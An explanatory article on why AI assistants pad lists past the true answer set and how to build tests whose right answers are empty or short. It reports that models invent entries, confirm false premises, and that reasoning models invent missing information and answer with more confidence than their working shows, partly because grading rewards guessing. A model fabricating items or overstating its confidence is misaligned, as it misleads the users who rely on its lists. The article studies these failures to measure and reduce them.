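# Teaching AI assistants to return an empty or very short list when that is the right answer

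## What a correct empty or short list is

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to list things like the tasks in a set of meeting notes, the errors in an essay, or the papers that meet some condition. Sometimes only one item qualifies, or none does, and the right reply is then a list of one or a plain statement that there is nothing to list. The language models behind these assistants often list more than that. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable models on documents that held no item of the requested kind, and 34.9% of the replies listed something anyway. Training models to stop this is delicate, because a model that always answered "none" would never list too many items but would miss the ones that qualify.

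This example uses an invented mailbox of 100 emails. For each email, a user gives the assistant the full text and the same instruction: "List all the requests in this email." Thirty of the emails contain no requests (these are mostly newsletters and thank-you notes), 40 contain one, 20 contain two and 10 contain three, for a total of 110 requests.

The instruction is a *list request*, which asks for every item that meets a condition and may or may not state a number. The items that meet the condition form the *true answer set*, which has between zero and three members for each of these emails. *Padding* is any entry outside that set, whether the model invented it or copied real text of the wrong kind. A *missed item* is a member of the set that the list leaves out. A *false empty* is a reply of "none" when at least one item qualifies.

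These terms assume that it is clear what belongs in the set, but for some sets it isn't. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk counts. Requests have a milder version of the problem, since an email can contain the same request twice in different words, and Barali and Paudel had to write a rule to settle which reading to use.

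*Precision* is the share of listed items that are true, and *recall* is the share of true items that the list contains. The two can differ widely on a single email. Barali and Paudel print one from the Enron archive in which Alan asks a colleague what percentage of working time would go to one group of legal matters, and adds that the accounting group knows the figure will be a guess. The email contains one request, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small model using a format that required at least three entries, returned three: the question, the remark about the accounting group, and "Thanks, Alan". Only the question is a true item, so precision is 1/3. The list contains it, so recall is 1. All three entries are real text from the email, so a check for invented content would pass them all.

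A list containing only the question would have scored 1 on both precision and recall. "None" would have been a false empty, with a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0. On the 30 emails without a request, even the right answer gives 0/0 for both, so F1, the usual single figure that combines them, is undefined.

### Four situations behind a short reply

A reader who sees "none" cannot tell what produced it. It could come from any of four situations, and each calls for different words.

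| Situation | Example from the mailbox | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| The set is known to be empty | A two-line thank-you note, supplied in full | "This email contains no requests." |
| The search found nothing but was incomplete | An email whose attachment failed to open | "I found no requests in the body of the email. The attachment did not open, so I have not checked it." |
| The question rests on a false premise | "List the requests in Dana's email of 4 May", when Dana sent nothing that day | "This mailbox has no email from Dana dated 4 May." |
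| The model does not know | "List everything Dana asked for at last year's board meeting", with no minutes to consult | "I don't know. I have no record of that meeting." |

Only the thank-you note justifies a flat "none". In Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, a blank field may mean only that nobody has filled it in, so an editor who knows that a set is empty can enter "no value". Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,600 such entries and cited Angela Merkel's children as an example.

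The unopened attachment is easy to mishandle because a failed lookup and an empty one can look alike to the model. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying what company AI agents must and must not do, describes an agent that assumes zero capacity when the facilities database has timed out. Song's remedy is to tag each piece of evidence with a status: resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and returned nothing), lookup error, or stale. An empty match can justify answering "none" if the source covers enough, but a lookup error never can. An *honest null result* is a reply that claims no more than the search allows, and both "this email contains no requests" and "I found none in the body" can qualify.

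Answering "none" to the question about Dana's email of 4 May would be literally true but misleading. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) illustrates the problem with an imagined exchange. A user asks a student database which students failed a course in spring 1977 and gets "Nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed ("No") and how many passed ("Zero"), and only learns from a fourth question that nobody taught the course that term. Kaplan argued that people normally ask a question only if they think more than one answer is possible, so a bare "none" confirms the mistaken belief behind the question. When a query to his own system, CO-OP, came back empty, the system ran the parts of the query separately. If, for example, the database held no linguistics courses, it reported that instead of "None". An assistant can do the same with a mailbox by searching for Dana and for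 the date separately.

Later work kept Kaplan's rule. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of questions with false premises, treats the corrected premise as the right response. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) points out that when a user asks for the stock symbol of Mars candy, "there is no such symbol" tells them more than "unanswerable".

But a correction also needs evidence. An assistant that says "there is no such email" because it failed to find one makes the same mistake as with the unopened attachment. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13 of them. They also tested methods for detecting false premises, and those that caught more tended to reject more true premises as well. On a set of cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash,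 working without outside documents, rejected 93% of the false premises but accepted only 33% of the true ones.

For the board meeting, the right reply is *abstention*, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates questions that nobody could answer as posed from questions that a particular model cannot answer with enough confidence. In both cases, a model that abstains makes no claim about the set. It can truthfully say "I don't know what Dana asked for" even if she asked for ten things.

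Test builders also apply this distinction inconsistently. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) re-examined a set of questions about long PDFs, including 287 that begin with "how many". The original answer key gave 0 for 14 of these, where the thing asked about was absent, and "Not answerable" for 56 others, some nearly identical in form. An assistant that answers "none" to all 70 is marked wrong on the 56, and one that declines them all is marked wrong on the 14, however well it reads the documents.

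### Closed and open sources

Database researchers distinguish two extreme ways to interpret a missing fact. The *closed-world assumption* treats anything not in the database as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues imagine a database that lists Poland as Marie Curie's only citizenship. If someone asks whether she was Australian, the answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. Neither assumption works everywhere. A fully open reading can never produce a "no", and a fully closed one would wrongly deny that Curie was French.

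An email is about as closed as a source can be, because the full text is available and reading it to the end answers any question about what it says. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) gives the general condition. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", a firm "no" requires that the evidence be complete for its scope, S(E), and that the scope of the question, S(q), fall within that scope (S(q) ⊆ S(E)).

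Min and colleagues give the example of asking whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, has a certain phrase in its title. In each version of the example, the model sees the same titles, and none contains the phrase. The answer is "no" if those titles are the official index of the whole conference. It is "unknown" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or if they are the complete index of only the main track, because another track could include a matching paper. They call answering "no" without enough evidence *over-closure*, and answering "unknown" when the evidence supports a "no" *under-closure*.

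Over-closure is a wider category than the false empty because it includes guesses of "none" that happen to be right. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents, applies the same standard. One of its questions is whether anybody wrote a postmortem for a certain escalation, and a correct "no" counts only if the agent checked the places where a postmortem would be.

"None" can be wrong even when the source is a single complete document. Zhang's test is that the container named in the question must exist and the thing must be verifiably absent from it. A question about bicycles in a street photograph passes if the photograph shows three cars, a box truck and no bicycle. A question about pages 200 to 205 of a shorter document fails because those pages don't exist. A request for the icons that do *not* appear in a status bar also fails, because nobody can list them all. The hardest case to catch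 was a question about "another two companies" with phone numbers in a slide deck. Two rounds of review found no such companies, but an automatic check then found one, so "none" would have been false.

With the web, or with a model's own memory, there is usually no end to read to. Failed searches still carry information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that looks for something in old records. Suppose the item is there with probability *p*, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. By Bayes' rule, after *k* failed searches the probability that it is there has fallen to

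p(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With *p* and α both at one half, the formula gives 1/3 after one failure, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. The result keeps shrinking but reaches zero only if a single search is certain to find an item that exists. The formula also treats searches as independent, and rewording a query for the same search engine hardly makes the second search independent of the first. So the honest report from an open source is usually "I searched these places and found nothing".

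There are exceptions, because parts of an open source can be closed. An official register, for example, may list everyone it should. A stated total can also show that a list is complete. If a reliable page gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the list already has 218 correct names, any further name is wrong.

An assistant needs the same evidence for a one-item list as for an empty one. If a lookup tool returns every match, or one match and the total, the assistant can tell whether exactly one record fits. If the tool returns only the first match, the result looks the same whether one record fits or two, as *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains. The reader probably won't suspect that there may be another match, since people tend to assume a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues note that a sentence about Curie taking her daughters Irène and Eve to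 school suggests that she had no other children. If the tool stops at the first match, the assistant should say so.

### When a longer list is what the user wants

A request for twenty possible café names has no set of correct answers, so no name on the list can be padding in the sense used here. Giving only one name would be unhelpful.

First-pass screening is different because, although there is a true answer set, the user would rather delete wrong entries than miss a right one. An example is a lawyer searching the mailbox for anything that might commit a client to a deadline. When Barali and Paudel forced every list to hold at least three or five entries, the models found 91% of the true items, against 83% with no minimum, but the average number of extra entries per list rose from 2.40 to 3.19. At those rates, the lists for the mailbox would include about nine more of its 110 requests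 and about 80 more entries to delete. The lawyer might well accept that, but someone who wants a to-do list would not. A forced minimum is also crude because it lengthens even the lists for emails that contain no requests. Asking for "anything that could be read as a request" seems a more sensible way to get an inclusive list, although Barali and Paudel did not test it.

Many users want something in between, a strict list with a note on anything that came close. Database researchers call the loosening of a condition *relaxation*. *Détermination Automatique des Fonctions d'Appartenance* (2020), a French thesis on flexible database queries, lists it as one of four kinds of cooperative reply, alongside the correction of false premises. If Dana's email mentions the slides without asking for them, the assistant could write: "No requests. Possibly of interest: Dana says she would love to see the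 slides some time." In structured output, the note can go in a second field, so that the list stays empty and a program that counts its entries gets zero.

Under Zhang's rules, a reply to an unanswerable question fails if it declines and then offers the nearest figure, because offering a figure counts as answering. An evaluator who wants to allow labelled near matches has to say so in the grading instructions.

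### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and anyone who wants to change how it handles list requests has to decide where to intervene.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Wen and colleagues surveyed the field and found no research on abstention in pretraining.

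*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce the answers developers want, using example requests paired with those answers. A mailbox example would pair one email with its checked list, and for 30 of the 100 emails the answer would be "no requests". Several studies in the survey report that training on examples of declining makes a model decline more often, including when it should answer.

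A *reward model* is a second model that scores responses. People, or another AI system, compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train the reward model to predict those choices.

In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant writes responses, which are scored by either a reward model or a program that checks them against an answer key. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from a reward model that learned from raters who tended to prefer three entries to one, training will push the assistant towards listing three entries for Alan's email too.

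## Why models fill a list past its true length

A language model writes a list one fragment of text at a time. After each item, it either starts another or does something else, such as ending the reply. Training gives each option a probability, and those probabilities determine the length of the list. When the correct list is empty, the same choice comes before the first item.

Small errors in this choice add up. Suppose a model lists every true item and then, each time it should stop, writes another entry with probability *c*. The expected number of extra entries per list is c + c² + c³ + …, or c/(1 − c). Across the mailbox of 100 emails, the expected total is 25 extra entries if *c* is 0.2 and 100 if *c* is 0.5. *c* probably changes as the list grows, because each entry becomes part of the text that the model continues.

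A model that lists in one pass, without a structure fixed in advance, has no principled way to tell when its list is complete, according to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026). It can therefore stop too early as well as too late. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models writing out the full set of acceptable answers for a test mostly left valid answers out, even though they were good at judging whether a given answer belonged. Padding is also easier to catch than omission, because a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry on the page but has to redo the search to find a missing one.

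### What training teaches about stopping

Pretraining teaches a model little about ending a reply. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Loops to Oops* that developers often pretrain on sequences of a fixed length, so a *base model* (one with no later training) doesn't produce the marker that ends a text. It ends a list by changing the subject, often to another list. Its training data probably contains few empty lists, since a writer with nothing to list rarely writes the heading.

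Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, makes the end marker more likely. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts. The tuned versions more often gave fewer than three items, which is always too few on this benchmark. The share of such replies rose from 3.6% to 29.0% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 6.3% to 11.0% and 10.2% to 20.2% for two Qwen 3.5 models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may make models more conservative. But the base models were given five worked examples before each question and the tuned ones none, so the examples may have led the base models to write longer lists.

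### Repetition and invention in older models

Ivgi and colleagues studied what models write once the true items run out. They collected 95 trivia questions with complete answer sets of at most 15 items (their appendix gives the limit as 10). They turned each question into the opening of a 25-item list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by a new line with "1." The rings have only five colours, so at least 20 of the 25 entries had to be wrong or repeated.

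Each entry was labelled as correct, hallucinated or repeated. "Hallucinated" covers real things of the wrong kind as well as invented ones. In one 25-entry list of planets, the model gave the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then 12 repeats of the last four. Other lists tended to follow the same order, with correct entries first, hallucinated ones next and repeats last. The planet list would have been correct and complete if the model had stopped after the eighth entry.

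The main comparison used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Larger models gave more correct entries, more wrong ones and fewer repeats. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter model mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and with more training it replaced repeats with both correct and wrong entries.

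Asking for a specific number of items pushes a model to fill the list, but the same pattern appeared when no number was given. When Ivgi and colleagues removed "25" from the prompts, repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as the size of the Pythia models increased, while wrong entries rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

A second test, *FakeQAMPARI*, uses 100 questions from an existing set called QAMPARI, with the subjects replaced by invented names. One prompt asks for 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, who does not exist, so the true answer set is empty. Hallucinated entries made up about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. None of the models declined. This is weak evidence about modern assistants, because these were base models and the prompt already included the "1." that opens the first item. Pretraining rewards continuing such a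 prompt with a plausible title.

Instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less but gave more wrong entries than their base versions. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gave fewer entries of every kind because it often ended the reply early or changed the subject. The hallucination rate among its entries stayed about the same. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which may explain the early stops. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training stage.

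Ivgi and colleagues also tried to show base models how to stop by giving them three examples of lists that ended early. One was introduced as a list of 25 moons of Mars but named only Phobos and Deimos before a new list began. Pythia and another family, OLMo, stopped slightly more often but still gave over seven wrong entries per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 left up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average, although the share of wrong entries still rose with model size.

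For instruction-tuned models, Ivgi and colleagues replaced the examples with an instruction to list only facts the model was sure of and stop when it could recall no more. Nearly all of these models then gave more wrong entries. The researchers concluded that such behaviour is unavoidable under uncertainty, but that seems too strong given how much the examples helped Llama.

A model can also seem to have learned to stop when it has only learned to write short lists. After seeing the examples, one small Pythia model changed the subject very often, but it nearly always wrote five items, often including repeats, and then wrote the same list again. A test set whose answers mostly had about five items would have made it look well trained.

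### What newer models do

No one seems to have published a rerun of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, so the more recent evidence is indirect. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and found that larger models within a family got stuck in loops less often. This supports the part of the 2024 result about repetition, but does not show whether wrong entries replace the repeats.

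In *HalluHard*, a test built on conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, more capable models hallucinated less (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 family, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 60.0% for Opus, the largest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the opposite trend from 2024, because Fan and colleagues mostly measured the share of claims that were unsupported, while Ivgi and colleagues counted wrong entries per list. A model that replaces repeats with a mixture of true and false entries can do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

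Newer models sometimes decline to answer when the subject doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others, worded the same way, about obscure real ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and guessed more when it was real but obscure. So the FakeQAMPARI result, in which no model ever declined, no longer describes current assistants. But these questions asked for a short answer rather than a list, and Fan and colleagues found that models declined much less often in long replies.

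*ListQA* gives some idea of how long current models' lists are. People graded the entries that three models gave for about 200 of its questions.

| Model | Entries per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 7.0 | 15.5% | 19.1% |

The average answer in the full benchmark has 4.67 items, so the two stronger models wrote lists of nearly the right length, but most of their entries were wrong. The weakest model wrote the longest lists. A check that only counted entries would pass many of these lists. *ListQA* has no questions whose correct answer is one item or none, so it can't show whether the models would also have stopped there.

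### Why a guess scores at least as well as silence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general explanation in two parts, one of which concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will get such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect wrong answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. This helps explain why a model lists wrong entries from memory, but not why it continues a list past its true length.

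The other part concerns grading. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess is right with probability *p*, the expected score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the score for silence is 0. Guessing is never worse, and it is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Models tuned to do well on such benchmarks would learn to guess. Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers.

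The grader's scoring method determines whether the same argument favours an extra entry in the list. In Alan's email, the question about working time is clearly a request. Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to the remark about the accounting group being a second request. It can list only the question, or both the question and the remark.

| Scoring rule | Expected score, question alone | Expected score, both | Adding the remark pays when |
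|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − p/2 | 1 | p > 0 |
| F1 | 1 − p/3 | 2/3 + p/3 | p > 1/2 |
| Whole list right or wrong | 1 − p | p | p > 1/2 |

Grading by recall alone rewards any entry with some chance of being true, just as right-or-wrong grading rewards any guess. The other two rules reward an extra entry only if it is more likely true than false. So the guessing argument does not apply to every way of grading a list.

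F1 becomes more lenient when the list is already poor. If a list has *m* entries, of which *k* are correct, and the true answer set has *n* items, then F1 is 2k/(m + n). Adding an entry that is true with probability *p* changes the expected score to 2(k + p)/(m + n + 1). This is an improvement when

p > k/(m + n),

which is half the current F1. For example, a list of five entries with two correct, against a true set of five, has an F1 of 0.4, so any further entry with more than a 20% chance of being true raises the expected score. The best model on *ListQA* scored below 37% without extended reasoning. At that level, F1 rewards entries that are probably wrong.

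An empty set raises a separate issue because "none" is an answer, unlike "I don't know". Suppose an email contains one doubtful request, which is real with probability *p*, and nothing else that could count. If the grader gives a point for a correct "none", that reply scores 1 − *p* on average and listing the request scores *p*, so even strict right-or-wrong grading favours "none" when *p* is below one half. But if the grader treats "none" as a refusal and gives it no points, listing the request is always at least as good. The same holds when a test has no empty sets, because "none" is then never correct. On *ListQA*, for example, every answer has at least three items, and any shorter list gets zero for format.

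Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark grading rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much of any model's guessing it causes. Raters' preference for answers that look complete could produce the same habit. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are mostly single factual questions. They suggest extending the framework to open-ended replies by counting any reply that contains a falsehood as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If any falsehood makes the whole reply an error, adding an entry to a list can never improve its grade and may lower it, so this grading would discourage padding but do nothing to discourage missed items.

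Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every computable model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The proof by Mohsin and colleagues goes through all possible models and, for each one, picks an input and defines the true answer as something other than the model's output. By that definition "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, so the two groups are partly using the word differently. The proof also doesn't show that a model must pad the lists for 100 particular emails, because the true answers for those emails don't depend on what the model writes. Mohsin and colleagues do agree with Kalai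 and colleagues that grading that gives no credit for uncertainty encourages fabrication.

### How a model recognises a subject

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model when it guesses. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into simpler signals, and found signals that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. By strengthening or weakening these signals, they could make a model refuse to answer about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the signals in a base model, but the same signals also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use.

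According to Kazei, Anthropic researchers led by Lindsey confirmed in 2025 that recognition suppresses refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this account, the model responds by default that it can't answer, and recognising the subject switches that default off.

A model would then be most at risk of error on half-familiar subjects, because it might recognise the name without knowing the facts. That fits what Fan and colleagues found with obscure artworks and papers. They suggest that invented items leave no consistent trace in the training data, while obscure real ones often leave enough to make a guess worthwhile. This remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the models' internal workings.

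Kazei's own experiments suggest that small models instead attempt an answer by default. He asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts that its training data probably contained, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year, so the model seems to have been reacting to the date rather than to gaps in its knowledge. Kazei found no distinct internal signal for making things up. He describes it as the model's usual attempt at an answer when the fact is missing.

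He also pushed the model's internal state towards refusal just before it began to reply. This made it open with the first words of a refusal, usually "As…", but it went on to decline in only about a third of those replies and gave an answer in the rest. Forcing the opening words alone led the model to decline equally often. If the same holds for lists, getting a small model to begin with "This email contains no…" would not reliably stop it from listing something afterwards.

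Recognition could explain padding when the subject is invented or obscure, since the model must first decide whether to answer. It explains less about the planet list, because a model that recognises the solar system is right to start listing planets but needs some other signal to stop after Neptune. The recognition studies examined whether a model answers or refuses a question, and did not test for a signal that a list is complete.

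Missing knowledge is an even harder way to explain the mailbox case, because the model doesn't need to recall anything. It clearly matters for lists written from memory. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page behind each question, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%. But Barali and Paudel's models padded empty lists even when given the full document. Ivgi and colleagues left lists drawn from a supplied text to future work. For those lists, it is more likely that the model misjudges what counts as a request, or has learned to produce a list when asked for one.

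## Building a test set whose right answers are short or empty

Public benchmarks of list questions mostly test long answers, so anyone who wants to measure padding will probably have to build a test. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) has no empty sets because it required at least five answers to every question and replaced any that fell below five during checking. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) started from queries with two to 20 answers. Crowdworkers then removed some answers from about half of the queries, but the paper doesn't report whether any query lost all of them. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) discarded queries with 5,000 answers or more. Its median question has 11 answers, and the paper mentions no lower limit and gives no count of empty sets. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*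 (Dumitru, 2025) presents TLQA, which asks for lists of people or things with their dates. According to the abstract, models often fail to give complete lists, but it includes no figure for empty ones.

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *SPADER* (2026), on multi-answer questions, lists both QAMPARI and QUEST among its datasets.

Long answer sets can make padding look harmless. In one version of RoMQA, the model sees 100 candidates and has to pick the ones that answer the question. Listing all 100 scored 33.5 F1, while OPT-175B, a large model of the time, scored 38.5 after seeing eight examples. If a question had no right answer, all 100 items on that list would be wrong.

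### Closed sources and written counting rules

The first step is to choose closed sources, such as single emails, short reports or tables.

Generating the source from data makes the right answers more certain but the test more artificial. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a synthetic collection of 50,000 entities, each with an explicit list of attributes. A program can compute the exact answer to any query about them, including an empty one. A good test might use both real emails, for realism, and generated records, to check the answer key.

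Test cases with empty answers may be too easy if they are collected by pairing questions with documents and keeping the pairs that don't match. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a set of questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, has many questions with no answer in the accompanying Wikipedia article. The paper attributes this mainly to small Wikipedias, which made irrelevant articles more likely to be matched with questions. A model can reject such a pair by noticing that the topic is wrong. An assistant looking for requests in a mailbox has a harder task, because the email is usually about the right topic but contains no request.

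The second step is to write down what counts as one item. For the mailbox, the rules have to settle at least these cases:

- "Let me know if you have any questions", which is a request in form only
- "Please send the slides and the budget", which could be one request or two
- a request inside an older message quoted at the bottom
- a request addressed to somebody else on the thread

Specific rules work better than sweeping ones. Zhang found a question about a company's "total debt" whose answer depended on whether leases counted. Rewording it as all debt plus all lease liabilities settled the lease question but left unclear whether to count $41 million of short-term borrowing that appeared only in a note. The final version named specific balance sheet lines. Questions about lists that change over time also need a date, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran required one wherever it mattered.

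The prompt should state any rule that the model could not reasonably infer. In 38 of his 106 corrections, Zhang changed the question rather than the answer. If the test is meant to use a short, natural instruction like "List all the requests in this email", it is fairer to leave out emails where the number of requests depends on an unstated rule.

### Filling the cells by true count

The third step is to group the documents by the number of true items (zero, one, two, and three or more) and choose documents to fill each group. The example mailbox has 30 emails with no requests but only ten with three, so it would give little evidence of whether an assistant that had learned to keep lists short was now missing items. Groups of equal size are better for this. Barali and Paudel aimed for 15 documents per count from zero to three in each of their nine sets. A few documents with five or six items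 are also useful, because a model that never lists more than three can still pass on all the documents with three or fewer.

The number of test emails whose right answer is an empty list limits how low a padding rate the test can confirm. If a model pads none of *n* such emails, its true padding rate could still be as high as the *r* that solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, at the usual 95% confidence level.

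| Empty emails, none padded | Padding rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Fifteen empty emails are enough to show that a model has a serious padding habit, but not that the habit is gone.

The cells should differ in count and as little else as possible. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition in which models had to answer questions from supplied passages. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a program could handle them by checking for missing text and replying "I don't know". The mailbox has a milder form of this problem, since most of its emails without requests are newsletters and thank-you notes. A model could learn that newsletters contain no requests without learning to recognise a request. The builder should therefore add newsletters that contain requests and long work emails from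 colleagues that contain none.

### What SQuAD 2.0 taught about tempting wrong answers

SQuAD was an early and widely used test in which a model answered questions about a paragraph by picking words from it. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could do well by choosing whatever words looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer.

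Paid crowdworkers wrote these questions. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph says that certain later wildlife laws met with little opposition. A worker asked which laws faced significant opposition, and the tempting wrong answer was "later laws".

Unanswerable questions written by people were much harder for the models than those made by a program. The researchers trained and tested the same models on each of three kinds of unanswerable question. The best score was 89.6 F1 when a program made the questions by swapping words, 83.0 when a program paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 67.6 when people wrote the questions. About half of the models' wrong answers to the human-written questions were exactly the tempting ones, and the same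 was true of people's wrong answers.

SQuAD 2.0 did not stay difficult. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a newer model had reached 83% on it by 2019, so a test of this kind needs new questions from time to time.

For list requests, the tempting wrong answer is a near miss, a passage that resembles an item but isn't one, such as the remark about the accounting group in Alan's email. Every email whose correct list is empty should contain at least one near miss, or the test will measure only whether the model can recognise an irrelevant document.

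### Twins that differ in one item

The fourth step is to make *twins*, which are two versions of a document that differ only in whether they contain a qualifying item. One email might read, "Could you send me the slides before Friday? I'd like to show them to the board." Its twin could read, "Thank you for sending me the slides before Friday. I showed them to the board." Both mention the slides, the deadline and the board, and they are nearly equal in length, but only the first contains a request.

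Rewriting the item is better than deleting it, since deletion makes the empty version shorter and may leave an obvious gap. The changes crowdworkers made for SQuAD 2.0 suggest how to do it. In a sample of 100 of their questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and nine added or removed a negation. After each change, someone has to reread the whole email, because a leftover sentence such as "Let me know if that's a problem" might count as a request by itself.

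Test writers can also keep the document and change the instruction. For the same email, "List the requests that have a deadline" might have one answer and "List the requests that involve travel" might have none. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* describes QUEST+VARIANTS, an extension of QUEST that builds companion queries from the same conditions and changes only how "and", "or" and "not" connect them. Zhong and colleagues also grouped related questions, and gave each group the score of its worst answer. Their best system fell from 63.8 F1 to 37.9 on this measure, so averaging over separate questions had hidden a lot of inconsistency.

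A pair of twins can show what a single empty email cannot.

| Reply when the email has one request | Reply to the empty twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the request | "None" | The model is responding to the text |
| "None" | "None" | A habit of answering "none", or a request that is hard to spot |
| Lists the request | Lists something | A habit of listing, or a near miss that fooled the model |
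| "None" | Lists something | Noise, or a mistake in the answer key |

Suppose two assistants each answer "none" to 95% of the emails that contain no request. On the paired versions that do contain one, the first answers "none" 5% of the time and the second 85%. They score the same on the emails without requests, but removing the request raises the first assistant's rate of "none" answers by 90 percentage points and the second's by only 10.

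Some twins should both have non-empty answers that differ by one item, such as one request versus two. Otherwise a model could pass just by detecting whether the answer should be empty. Both twins should also go in the same set, either training or test, because training on one would expose the model to most of the other.

### Abstaining by habit and abstaining for a reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary context, or be unclear about what the user wants. For most of these, the right response is to say "I don't know" or correct the user. When the right answer is an empty list, the model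 should give a definite "none" instead, so a good score on AbstentionBench does not show that a model handles empty lists well.

Its best-known result concerns *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. Some of the unanswerable problems in those subjects were crude twins of ordinary problems, which the researchers made by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They also expressed more doubt in their working than in their answers, which were still definite.

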